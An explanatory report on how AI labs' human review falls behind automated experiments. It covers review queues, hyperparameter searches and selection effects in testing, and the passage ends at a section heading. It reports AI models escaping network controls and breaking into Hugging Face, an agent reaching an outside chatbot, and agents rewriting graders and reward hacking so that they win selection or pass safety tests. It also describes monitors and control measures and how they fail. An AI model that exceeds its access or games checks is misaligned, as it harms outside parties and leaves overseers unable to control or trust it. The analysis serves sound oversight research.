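# Oversight when AI experiments run faster than people can review them

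## What is an AI experiment, and who reviews it?

Companies improve their AI models by running experiments. They change something about how a model learns, train it, test the result and keep the change if it helped. For a long time a researcher started each experiment by hand, and a colleague with a question about its safety could ask the researcher in person. Software now starts many experiments, often under the control of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The people who judge safety still read, discuss and meet at roughly the same pace as before.

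A *run* is one execution of a training or testing job with fixed code, data and settings. Suppose a hypothetical lab starts 1,000 runs a day and has eight reviewers. Each reviewer handles five requests a day, at about an hour and a half per request, so together they review 40 runs, or 4 percent. The other 960 either go ahead without review or wait in a queue, depending on the lab's rules.

### One experiment, from idea to decision

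Suppose a researcher at the invented lab thinks its coding model reasons for too long before answering, which costs money. She wants to penalise long reasoning during reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

She writes the code, perhaps thirty lines that subtract a little from the score for every extra page of reasoning. She picks the training tasks and sets the hyperparameters, such as the size of the penalty and the learning rate (how big a step the algorithm takes at each adjustment). A scheduler finds free machines and the run begins. Every few hours the run saves a checkpoint, which is a file of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Each checkpoint is a complete model that anyone with access to the file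 can load and use. A second job then tests the last checkpoint on coding problems, counts the words it uses and perhaps runs some safety tests. She uses the scores to decide whether to drop the idea, test it again, try it on a bigger model or add it to the recipe for the next release.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research in much the same way, into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing results. It defines oversight as understanding this process and exercising informed control over it. What a reviewer can understand changes a good deal during the process. Before the run there is a plan and some code, which a colleague can read in full. The run produces a file of numbers that nobody can read, and the reviewer also has whatever the tests measured.

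The penalty on long reasoning may well be harmless, but it could remove passages in which a model writes out an intention to cheat. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if its reasoning includes such passages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures. A reviewer who knew this would ask for one more test, but one who saw only "reduces running cost" on a request form probably would not.

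### How one path becomes hundreds

Nobody knows the right size of penalty in advance, so the researcher uses a *hyperparameter search*, which automatically tries many settings and keeps those that score best. Testing five penalties and five learning rates, with four random starting points for each combination, takes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 runs. If every run saves ten checkpoints, her one idea produces 1,000 saved models. Each is a *variant*, a version of a model that differs from others in settings, data, training method or amount of training. Ten researchers each testing an idea like hers would account for all the experiments the lab runs in a day.

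Put that way, the problem looks solvable, because ten ideas fit easily into 40 reviews. A reviewer can read the thirty lines once, check the largest and smallest penalty, and approve all 100 runs together. This creates a *pre-approved range*, a set of changes that someone has reviewed once and that later runs can use without a new human decision. It works as long as nothing unexpected happens inside the range.

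An *automated pipeline* is harder to deal with. It is software, often including AI agents, that proposes, launches, scores and follows up experiments without a person at each step. For example, an agent might find that the penalty hurts accuracy on long problems. It rewrites the grader to waive the penalty there, launches fifty runs, finds that the model now pads short problems to make them count as long, and rewrites the grader again. By evening the variants differ in their code as well as their settings, and nobody has written down a range that covers them.

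Chan and colleagues list this volume among the ways automation increases the need for oversight. They call the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets the *oversight gap*. They also list ways automation could narrow the gap. Agents leave far more complete logs than human researchers do, and people who no longer write routine code could spend the time on review. But Chan and colleagues point out that people could also spend that time making models more capable, so whether the gap is growing or shrinking needs to be measured at each company.

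The invented lab is realistic by current standards. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical problem in fluid dynamics. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company cites this as one reason for strict controls during research, along with the many training operations that run without a person checking each one.

### Who looks, and how long it takes

An experiment can go through several kinds of human review. The *review cycle* is the time from a request for approval to the decision. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a large developer and vary a lot between companies.

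| Review | Who does it | What they judge | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | A colleague of the author | Whether the change does what its author intends | Hours to a day |
| Compute approval | A team lead, or the staff who allocate machines | Whether the run is worth the machines | Minutes for small runs, days or weeks for the largest |
| Safety testing | Safety and security researchers, hired experts | What a particular model can do and tends to do | Hours for automated tests, weeks for expert work |
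| Safety committee | Senior staff from several departments | Whether the evidence supports going ahead | Days to weeks |
| Executive or board sign-off | The chief executive or a delegate; a committee of the board | Whether to accept the risk that remains | Days; a board committee may look only afterwards |
| Outside evaluation | Independent research organisations, government institutes | Whether the developer's claims hold up | Weeks to months |

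Code review and compute approval come closest to reviewing individual runs, but safety is usually not their main purpose. The reviews in the lower half of the table are about safety, but they cover whole models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes how that lower half works. Staff first put a model through automated tests with thresholds fixed in advance, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which is slower work such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the SAG recommends for or against deployment.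 The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, which the board's Safety and Security Committee can review and the board can reverse.

The SAG has limited power over company leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and may decide without its participation. OpenAI writes that the group cannot "filibuster". The framework has a fast track for urgent risks but no deadline for ordinary cases, so if the SAG is slow, leadership can wait for it or go ahead without it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal companion document from May 2026, adds a written record of why the company considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding.

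OpenAI (2023) set up the SAG in the first version of the framework and announced a revision in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the text dates from 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. The SAG and the board committee have survived so far. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026 from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, was addressed to both as the bodies responsible for oversight. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the SAG may still check decisions and the board committee still supervises, according to 日本時事新聞. The position of the staff below them is less certain. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic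 risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Outside evaluators mostly work on finished or nearly finished models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes several forms of this work, including independent tests of dangerous capabilities and reviews of the company's own methods. The company went further in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside OpenAI as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls well short of what the company had promised.

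### Controls that do not need a committee each time

Developers also build checks into the work itself. A *gate* is a point that work may not pass until a person or software confirms that stated conditions hold. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes one at OpenAI. For Astra, its most capable model line of 2026, the company introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before wider internal use. The invented lab might have a cruder gate, such as a rule that no run gets more than a thousand chips until a second person agrees.

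A *monitor* is software, often an AI model, that reads what a run or an agent does and raises alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which are slower and use more computing. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system is practical at scale because people are involved only at this last stage, though OpenAI estimates that it still uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors.

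Review can also be slower in practice than planned. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network settings. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the job.

*Staged deployment* means making a model available to more people and for more powerful uses in steps, with a check before each step. OpenAI now has research, internal and external stages, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves to the next stage. The middle stage, *internal deployment*, is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems before or without public release. At this stage OpenAI's models can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI regards the step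 as a large change in risk.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries have used safety cases for decades. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and calls full safety cases an aspiration that the company is still working towards.

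### Review built for releases

Most of these review procedures took shape when developers made few important decisions. Training a leading model took months and an enormous budget, and the developer released it to the public on a single day, so it made sense to collect the evidence before then and have senior people read it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists the releases for which the company had published risk findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. A committee can keep up with six releases in a little under ten months, but the invented lab would start nearly 300,000 runs in that time.

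The 2025 framework follows the same logic. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only staff use them, and updates with unexpectedly large jumps in capability. OpenAI may also pick a checkpoint for review during development if it forecasts a severe risk. If staff fine-tune or compress a model that is below the danger threshold, the result ordinarily needs no further safety measures. This is a reasonable way to save reviewers' time, since most small changes do little, but it depends on somebody noticing the exceptions.

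In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody noticed in time to stop them. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A review process organised around releases therefore had little reason to examine it. The monitors had not been running on it either. Constantin relays an account from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

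The invented lab cannot realistically review every run. Its eight reviewers have about 60 working hours a day between them, or 3.6 minutes for each of 1,000 runs, which is hardly enough to open the code. Keeping the hour and a half per run would take 200 reviewers, and more every time the pipeline got faster. The lab could instead review the idea behind a batch of runs, the software that launches them, or only the few variants that go on to wider use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, as saying in August that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". That seems right, but a person or a program has to rate a run's risk before anybody has looked at it closely, and in July that rating was wrong.

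## How far have experiments outrun review?

The invented lab starts 1,000 runs a day and can review 40 of them. Real developers publish a fair amount about how much work their AI systems do, but much less about how much of it people check. Their figures come in different units, such as lines of code, dollars and hours of agent time, so it takes some work to estimate the real mismatch.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

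By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. That figure may be more accurate for experiments, because experimental code starts the runs.

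The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders can check that estimate only to a limited extent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment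 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The twofold figure is probably the best of these for measuring progress, but the eightfold one matters more for a reviewer, since a needless line of code still takes time to read. Suppose that in 2024 each engineer wrote one unit of code a day and read one unit by a colleague, so that two people knew every line. If each engineer now merges eight units, six and a half of them written by Claude under the engineer's direction, keeping to that standard means reading those six and a half units plus eight from colleagues. That is more than fourteen times as much reading, so an hour a day in 2024 would now be more than fourteen hours. Some of the new code is surely routine, but an engineer who skipped three quarters of the reading would still spend about three and a half hours a day on it.

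Large batches of small changes also add to reviewers' workload. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. At the invented lab, 800 separate reviews would occupy all eight reviewers for 20 working days.

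Anthropic gives each new model a test that resembles a small research project. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model, then repeatedly rewrites and times it to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that 52 is not a real-world training speedup, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The test is also unusually easy to oversee, because its goal and correctness checks stay fixed and nobody has to read the intermediate versions. In most research, somebody has to work out whether a gain is genuine, and a faster model does not necessarily speed up that work.

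Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and later in the same piece says that code review already has. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. Suppose a change takes nine hours to write and one hour to review. If writing becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 1.9 hours, and review goes from a tenth of the time to more than half. Even if writing took no time, the hour of review would keep the process from becoming more than ten times faster.

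A bottleneck in human review is partly good news, because it means work still waits for a person to check it. It also makes human review the obvious step to speed up. Anthropic already uses an automated Claude reviewer to read proposed code changes before they are merged.

OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) says that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation got 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June, staff at the 99th percentile of use regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day across parallel agents, which would take one person more than seven and a half working days to watch.

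Spending has risen too. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the median at $2,400, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top researchers use $23,000 a day. Spending is only a rough measure of work, since prices differ between models and a long chat costs money without starting a run. If a researcher needed an hour to check each agent-workday, review would have taken about three hours a day in August, which is hard but possible. If agent time has since quadrupled along with median spending, which the figures do not establish, review would now take more than twelve hours a day.

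OpenAI reports that in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. It does not give a total number of experiments. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot over that time, so agents may explain only part of the rise.

### When nobody needs to step in

Agents also finish more of their work alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Both the success rates and the task lengths are estimates. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

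People who step in to help an agent also informally review its work. In the six months that OpenAI covered in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so someone had looked at the work partway through, if only because it had gone wrong. Once an agent can finish alone, this review disappears without anyone deciding to drop it.

Anthropic describes a similar trend. Its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than a year ago, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as successful if the agent clearly did the task without requiring corrections. Users who have stopped checking also make no corrections, so some of the rise could in principle come from less scrutiny, but a rise this large is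 unlikely to come from that alone.

Success also varies by type of task. Udinmwen gives OpenAI's estimates as 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents that monitor runs could help with oversight, because reviewers have no time to do it themselves. But if agents failed to monitor 21 percent of the invented lab's runs properly, people would have to check 210 runs a day, five times what the reviewers can handle. An agent that is good at noticing a crashed run may also be much worse at noticing that a model has learned to cheat.

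### How much could people read?

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026), Simon Lermen estimates how much text automated researchers would produce. He assumes 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second, which makes 864 billion tokens a day, or about 10¹². He compares this with 1,000 people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, which makes 600 million words a week, or roughly 10⁸ a day. The agents would therefore write about ten thousand times as much as the people could read.

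A token is usually shorter than an English word. At three quarters of a word per token, and without Lermen's rounding, the ratio is about 7,500, which hardly changes the argument. Lermen expects the ratio to grow about a hundredfold between September 2026 and September 2030 if the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, which has doubled every seven months.

Lermen's inputs are open to dispute. The 10,000 agents are realistic, since OpenAI has already put that many on the Navier–Stokes problem. But 1,000 tokens a second is fast. In a 2025 announcement that Lermen cites, NVIDIA described that speed as a barrier its chips had just broken. Agents also have to wait for their experiments to finish, though Lermen assumes the lab would let other agents use the computing power in the meantime. Even if agents wrote 100 tokens a second and were idle nine tenths of the time,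 they would still produce about 75 times as much as the 1,000 people could read, and 1,000 full-time readers is a generous number.

It is harder to say which of those tokens anyone needs to read. A professor who supervises a doctoral student does not read every note the student makes, and much of what agents write is failed attempts, repeated commands and reasoning that led nowhere. To check the invented lab's penalty on long reasoning, a reviewer would want to see the code, the reason for the change, the test results and anything odd that happened during the run. If that came to 500 words per run, 1,000 runs a day would produce 500,000 words to review. Eight people reading 250 words a minute for seven and a half hours can read 900,000.

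The eight reviewers could read a page about every run with time to spare, but they could not review every run. Reading the page takes two minutes of a 90-minute review. The other 88 minutes go on checking whether the tests measured the right thing, asking for another test and deciding what to do. Lermen's estimate of the volume of text is convincing, but review is limited more by judgement than by reading speed.

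The quality of that judgement depends on who wrote the page. Lermen calls the process compression, and at his ratio each word that reaches a person represents about ten thousand. If the agent that did the work also writes the summary, the reviewer learns only what the agent put in it. A separate monitor could write it, but then the review is only as good as the monitor. Lermen doubts that monitors which read a model's reasoning will keep working, because researchers are already developing models that reason in forms people cannot read.

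Reviewers could also skip the summaries and read a random sample of complete transcripts. If each transcript is 100,000 words long, Lermen's 1,000 readers can finish about 860 a day. If agents cheat in one of every 100 transcripts, the readers will almost certainly find an example on the first day. If they cheat in one of every 1,000, the chance is 58 percent. But sampling is bad at finding single events like the July break-in at Hugging Face. If one agent does something dangerous once, the chance that anybody reads about it that day is about 1 in 7,500.

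### The queue

Reviewers can fall behind even when they have enough time on average, because requests do not arrive evenly. Queueing theory has a simple model for this. It treats the invented lab's eight reviewers as one fast server, and assumes that requests arrive at random and that reviews vary randomly in length. If the server can finish μ requests a day and λ arrive, the average time from request to decision is 1/(μ − λ) days, as long as λ is smaller than μ. With μ = 40, the results are:

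| Requests a day | How busy the reviewers are | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 90% | A quarter of a day |
| 38 | 95% | Half a day |
| 39 | 97.5% | One day |
| 39.8 | 99.5% | Five days |
| 1,000 | 100% | No stable average; the backlog grows by 960 a day |

Raising the number of requests from 36 to 39 a day makes the wait four times as long. Modelling the reviewers as eight separate people, who each need an hour and a half per request, adds about an eighth of a day to both waits and leaves the pattern the same. A lab that wants quick decisions therefore needs reviewers who are free some of the time, even though this looks like overstaffing on a budget.

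At 1,000 requests a day, the queue keeps growing. A request that arrives at the end of the first day has 960 others ahead of it and waits 24 working days. One that arrives at the end of the first week has 4,800 ahead of it and waits 120 working days, nearly half a year. By then the researcher has either dropped the idea or put it into a product, so in practice the lab has no review.

Real queues are probably longer than the model predicts, because pipelines submit requests in bursts. A single search of 100 runs would take up two and a half days of the lab's reviewing time if each run needed its own decision. If reviewers instead assessed the researchers' ten ideas a day, they would be busy only a quarter of the time, so the length of the queue depends almost entirely on what counts as one request.

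### Experiments that build on unreviewed results

A review backlog matters more when experiments build on one another, as they often do in automated research, because a late objection can then affect more than one result. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has released autoresearch, an open-source project in which AI agents research how to train nanochat, a small language model, on a single graphics processor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites it as an example of a fully automated loop in which no person reviews the intermediate results. In such a loop, an agent can change the code, train the model, check the score and start its next attempt from the better version.

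Suppose each experiment takes 30 minutes and a review takes two days. By the time the reviewer decides about one result, 96 further experiments may have built on it, one after another. That number rises to 192 if the request goes in on a Friday evening and the reviewers don't work weekends. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't make any single review faster. Cutting the review to one day still leaves 48 experiments, and only a review that takes less than half an hour would finish before the next experiment does. Even an urgent response can be too slow. In September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a job after a person had begun checking the alert, enough time for five more 30-minute experiments.

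Counting all 96 experiments somewhat overstates the problem, because most fail and the loop discards them. If one in ten improves the score, the invented lab ends up with about ten new changes on top of the first. If each new change has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that does not show up in the score, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 10 percent, compared with 62 percent for 96 changes.

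Suppose the reviewer rejects the original change, the penalty on long reasoning, because the model no longer writes down its intention to cheat. Some of the ten later changes may not work without the penalty, because the loop tuned them with it in place. Rerunning all ten takes only five hours, but the problem is harder to fix if somebody has already used one of the results in a large training run. Bodkin and colleagues point out that fixing a flaw in a trained model requires retraining, and that developers may not be able to detect the flaw at all.

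Reviewers can keep up with large runs more easily. If training takes three weeks, a two-day review can finish well before the next run starts. But developers use small, fast experiments to choose the recipe for the large runs. A reviewer who looks only at the large runs sees the recipe after those experiments have selected it, when changing it means giving up some performance.

### Is review getting thinner?

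The evidence so far concerns how much work there is to review. Reviewers' responses are easiest to see in open-source software, where the record is public and the volume of work has also grown. GitHub, which hosts most open-source software, handled roughly a billion commits, or saved changes, in all of 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic notes, it was handling 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year.

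Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which other people can comment on before somebody merges it. The study compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. It covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

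The study separates pull requests with traces of AI use from those without. It separately groups 42 "fleet operators", accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, too many for ordinary manual work.

| Pull requests | Share a person reviewed, early 2024 | Share a person reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
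|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | About 78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Traces of AI | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| Fleet operators | About 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The comment counts cover only pull requests that a person reviewed. Going by the first row, reviewers still look at the same share of ordinary pull requests but make less than half as many comments per line. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

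That reading is plausible, but the study's counts make it less dramatic. The average reviewed pull request with no trace of AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600. Reviewers left around 1.45 comments on each in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a drop of about a quarter. So most of the fall in comments per line comes from longer pull requests. If every line needs as much attention as before, reviewers still have not kept up with the extra code. But the line counts include generated files and copied libraries, which people rarely comment on. Developers may also use AI to fix small mistakes before a colleague sees them, so fewer comments could mean cleaner code.

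The drop for fleet operators looks more serious, particularly as their share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7 to 15.2 percent. But the drop is much smaller in the 332 repositories (project codebases) that were active in every quarter. In those, people reviewed 44 percent of the fleet operators' pull requests in June 2026, not far below the level of early 2024. Across all pull requests in these repositories, people reviewed about 77 percent in March 2024 and 78 percent in June 2026, while in the full sample the share fell from 77 to 68 percent. Established projects seem to have kept up their reviewing, and much of the unreviewed code comes from projects that are newer or less consistently active.

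The table's comparison between AI and human code is also less reliable than it looks. In a typical month, people reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests with traces of AI than of those without, by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappears when the researchers weight projects by their number of regular contributors. The group without traces also almost certainly contains a lot of AI-written code, since some tools leave no mark and developers can remove the marks of others. The researchers found traces in 17 percent of pull requests by the end of the study and treat that as a minimum. The undetected AI code might explain why comment rates for the two groups ended up so similar.

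The study also counts pull requests rather than runs. Someone can approve the code for a search once and then launch it a thousand times with different settings, and none of those runs would show up in the study. The researchers did not measure how long reviewers took either, so the study provides no evidence on whether review has become slower.

Frontier developers are probably under more strain than these projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of lines submitted each quarter by the median regular contributor in the study almost tripled, from about 6,000 to nearly 18,000. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024. The company can afford more reviewers and better tools than a volunteer project, but it would need a lot of both to make up the difference.

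Some employees of AI labs suggest that people there read less code than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, posting as roon, who writes that staff have "really no choice" but to have one copy of Astra read what another produced. By this account, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described four steps of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third, heading for the fourth. At the third step, people check the process only when something appears to have gone wrong. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run, and Claude starts most of them. Two employees' posts do not show how a whole company works, and both companies may well have stricter rules for their most sensitive code.

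Anthropic has begun to publish figures that could eventually help show how far experiments have outrun review. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions and how it divides its computing power. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all of this without understanding the work.

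## Why does the best of many variants look better than it is?

A reviewer with time for one variant in 25 will usually look at the one that scored best, because that is the one somebody wants to use. Its score is also the most likely to be too high. Every test score is partly luck, and the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. How much this matters depends on how many variants the search tries and how it chooses among them.

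### From 81 settings to one

Suppose the researcher at the invented lab has 81 combinations of settings to try, and training one of them fully takes 81 units of computing. (A unit could be one pass through the training data.) Training all of them fully would cost 81 × 81 = 6,561 units. *Successive halving* is much cheaper. It trains every setting briefly, drops the worst, and trains the rest for longer. The original version drops half the settings each time, but Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, recommend keeping only a third or a quarter. Keeping a third gives these rounds:

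| Round | Settings still in the search | Units per setting | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, about a sixteenth of 6,561, because the lab gives up early on most settings, 54 of the 81 after a single unit of training. If the lab continues from saved checkpoints instead of starting each round from scratch, the total falls to 297.

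Successive halving throws away settings that start slowly but finish well. A low learning rate is a likely example. Hyperband deals with this by running several versions of successive halving, some of which train settings for longer before dropping any. In Li and colleagues' example, the five versions start with 81, 27, 9, 6 and 5 settings, and the last one trains all five to the end. On three image-recognition datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than trying settings at random.

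Both methods waste time when many machines work in parallel, because no setting can move to the next round until the slowest run has finished. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) introduces an asynchronous version, ASHA, which promotes a setting as soon as it is in the top third of those that have finished the round so far. If no setting qualifies, the free machine starts a new one. The researchers ran ASHA on 500 machines at once. ASHA promotes some settings that later results show to be outside the top third. There are roughly √n of these among the first n settings, or about 32 among the first 1,000.

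ASHA also removes the pause between rounds of ordinary successive halving, when a person could conveniently review the 27 surviving settings before the next round begins. With ASHA, the lab does not even have to decide in advance how many settings to try.

*Population-based training*, described by Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), goes further by changing the settings during training. A group of models trains in parallel, and the software periodically compares their scores. It replaces a weak model's weights and settings with a stronger model's, changes those settings slightly, and continues training. No central program coordinates this. The final model may have inherited weights from several others with different settings, so a request form that lists one penalty and one learning rate would not describe how the lab made it. *Multiple-Frequencies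 Population-Based Training* (2025) notes that the method replaces unfortunate models with "luckier ones".

### What the ranking leaves out

These methods rank variants by whatever number the lab gives them, usually a measure of capability. Hyperband, for example, returns the setting with the lowest error recorded. A lab could include a safety score in the ranking, but it would have to run safety tests on all 81 variants, most of them after so little training that they may be too weak to show the behaviour being tested for. Testing only the winner before anyone puts it to real use takes less work.

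The other 80 variants then never get a safety test. Most are probably harmless, but a variant can do damage while it runs even if nobody plans to release it, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Discarded variants are also evidence about the idea behind them. If 30 of the 80 had stopped writing down their intentions to cheat, a reviewer would want to know, even if the winning variant still wrote its own down.

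Ranking by score can also favour the variants that a reviewer should worry about. Suppose that two of the 81 settings lead the model to learn *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the score instead of doing the task. If this adds ten points, both variants will probably survive every cut before the last. The winner is almost certainly a reward hacker, although only 2.5 percent of the candidates were. A reviewer who checked a random sample of the 81 would probably have concluded that reward hacking was rare.

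### Two hundred chances to pass

Suppose an unsafe variant passes a safety test 2 percent of the time. If 200 unsafe variants take the test, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8 percent. The chance that at least one passes is therefore 98 percent, and on average four pass.

A lab is unlikely to have 200 unsafe variants. If only ten of the 200 are unsafe, the chance that at least one passes falls to 18 percent. If the lab picks at random among the variants that pass, the overall chance of picking an unsafe one is about 0.1 percent, because about 190 safe ones pass too. But if the unsafe variants also score higher on capability, a search for the most capable variant will pick an unsafe one whenever one passes, so the risk is 18 percent.

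These figures assume that the variants' results are independent, but variants of the same model will often pass or fail together. If all 200 unsafe variants behave identically, either all of them pass or none do, and the chance that any pass is only 2 percent. The average number that pass is still four, but if they do pass, the lab has 200 unsafe variants with clean results. An agent that sees each result before it makes the next variant can also do better than independent guessing, because it can learn what passes the test.

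Luck inflates capability scores as well. Suppose 200 variants would each answer 90 percent of all possible questions correctly, and each takes a test of 500 questions. The standard deviation of a score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The highest of 200 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant will therefore appear about 3.7 points better than it is, with a score near 94 percent, although all 200 are equally good. (The bell curve is an approximation. The exact calculation gives 3.5 points.)

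The advantage grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 2.1 points for 10 variants to 4.3 for 1,000. Longer tests help more. With 2,000 questions, the 3.7 points would fall to 1.8.

This calculation also assumes that the variants' scores are independent, which would be roughly right if each variant got its own random questions. Usually all variants answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the rest. If the correlation between their answers is 0.75, the advantage from luck halves to about 1.8 points. But the shared questions may happen to be easy, which raises every score, and comparing the variants will not reveal this.

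Real variants also differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average. If the true pass rates vary as much as the noise does, the winner will score about 5.2 points above average, and half of that lead will reflect better quality. The other half will be noise, so the winner will probably do worse on its next test.

### Testing the winner again

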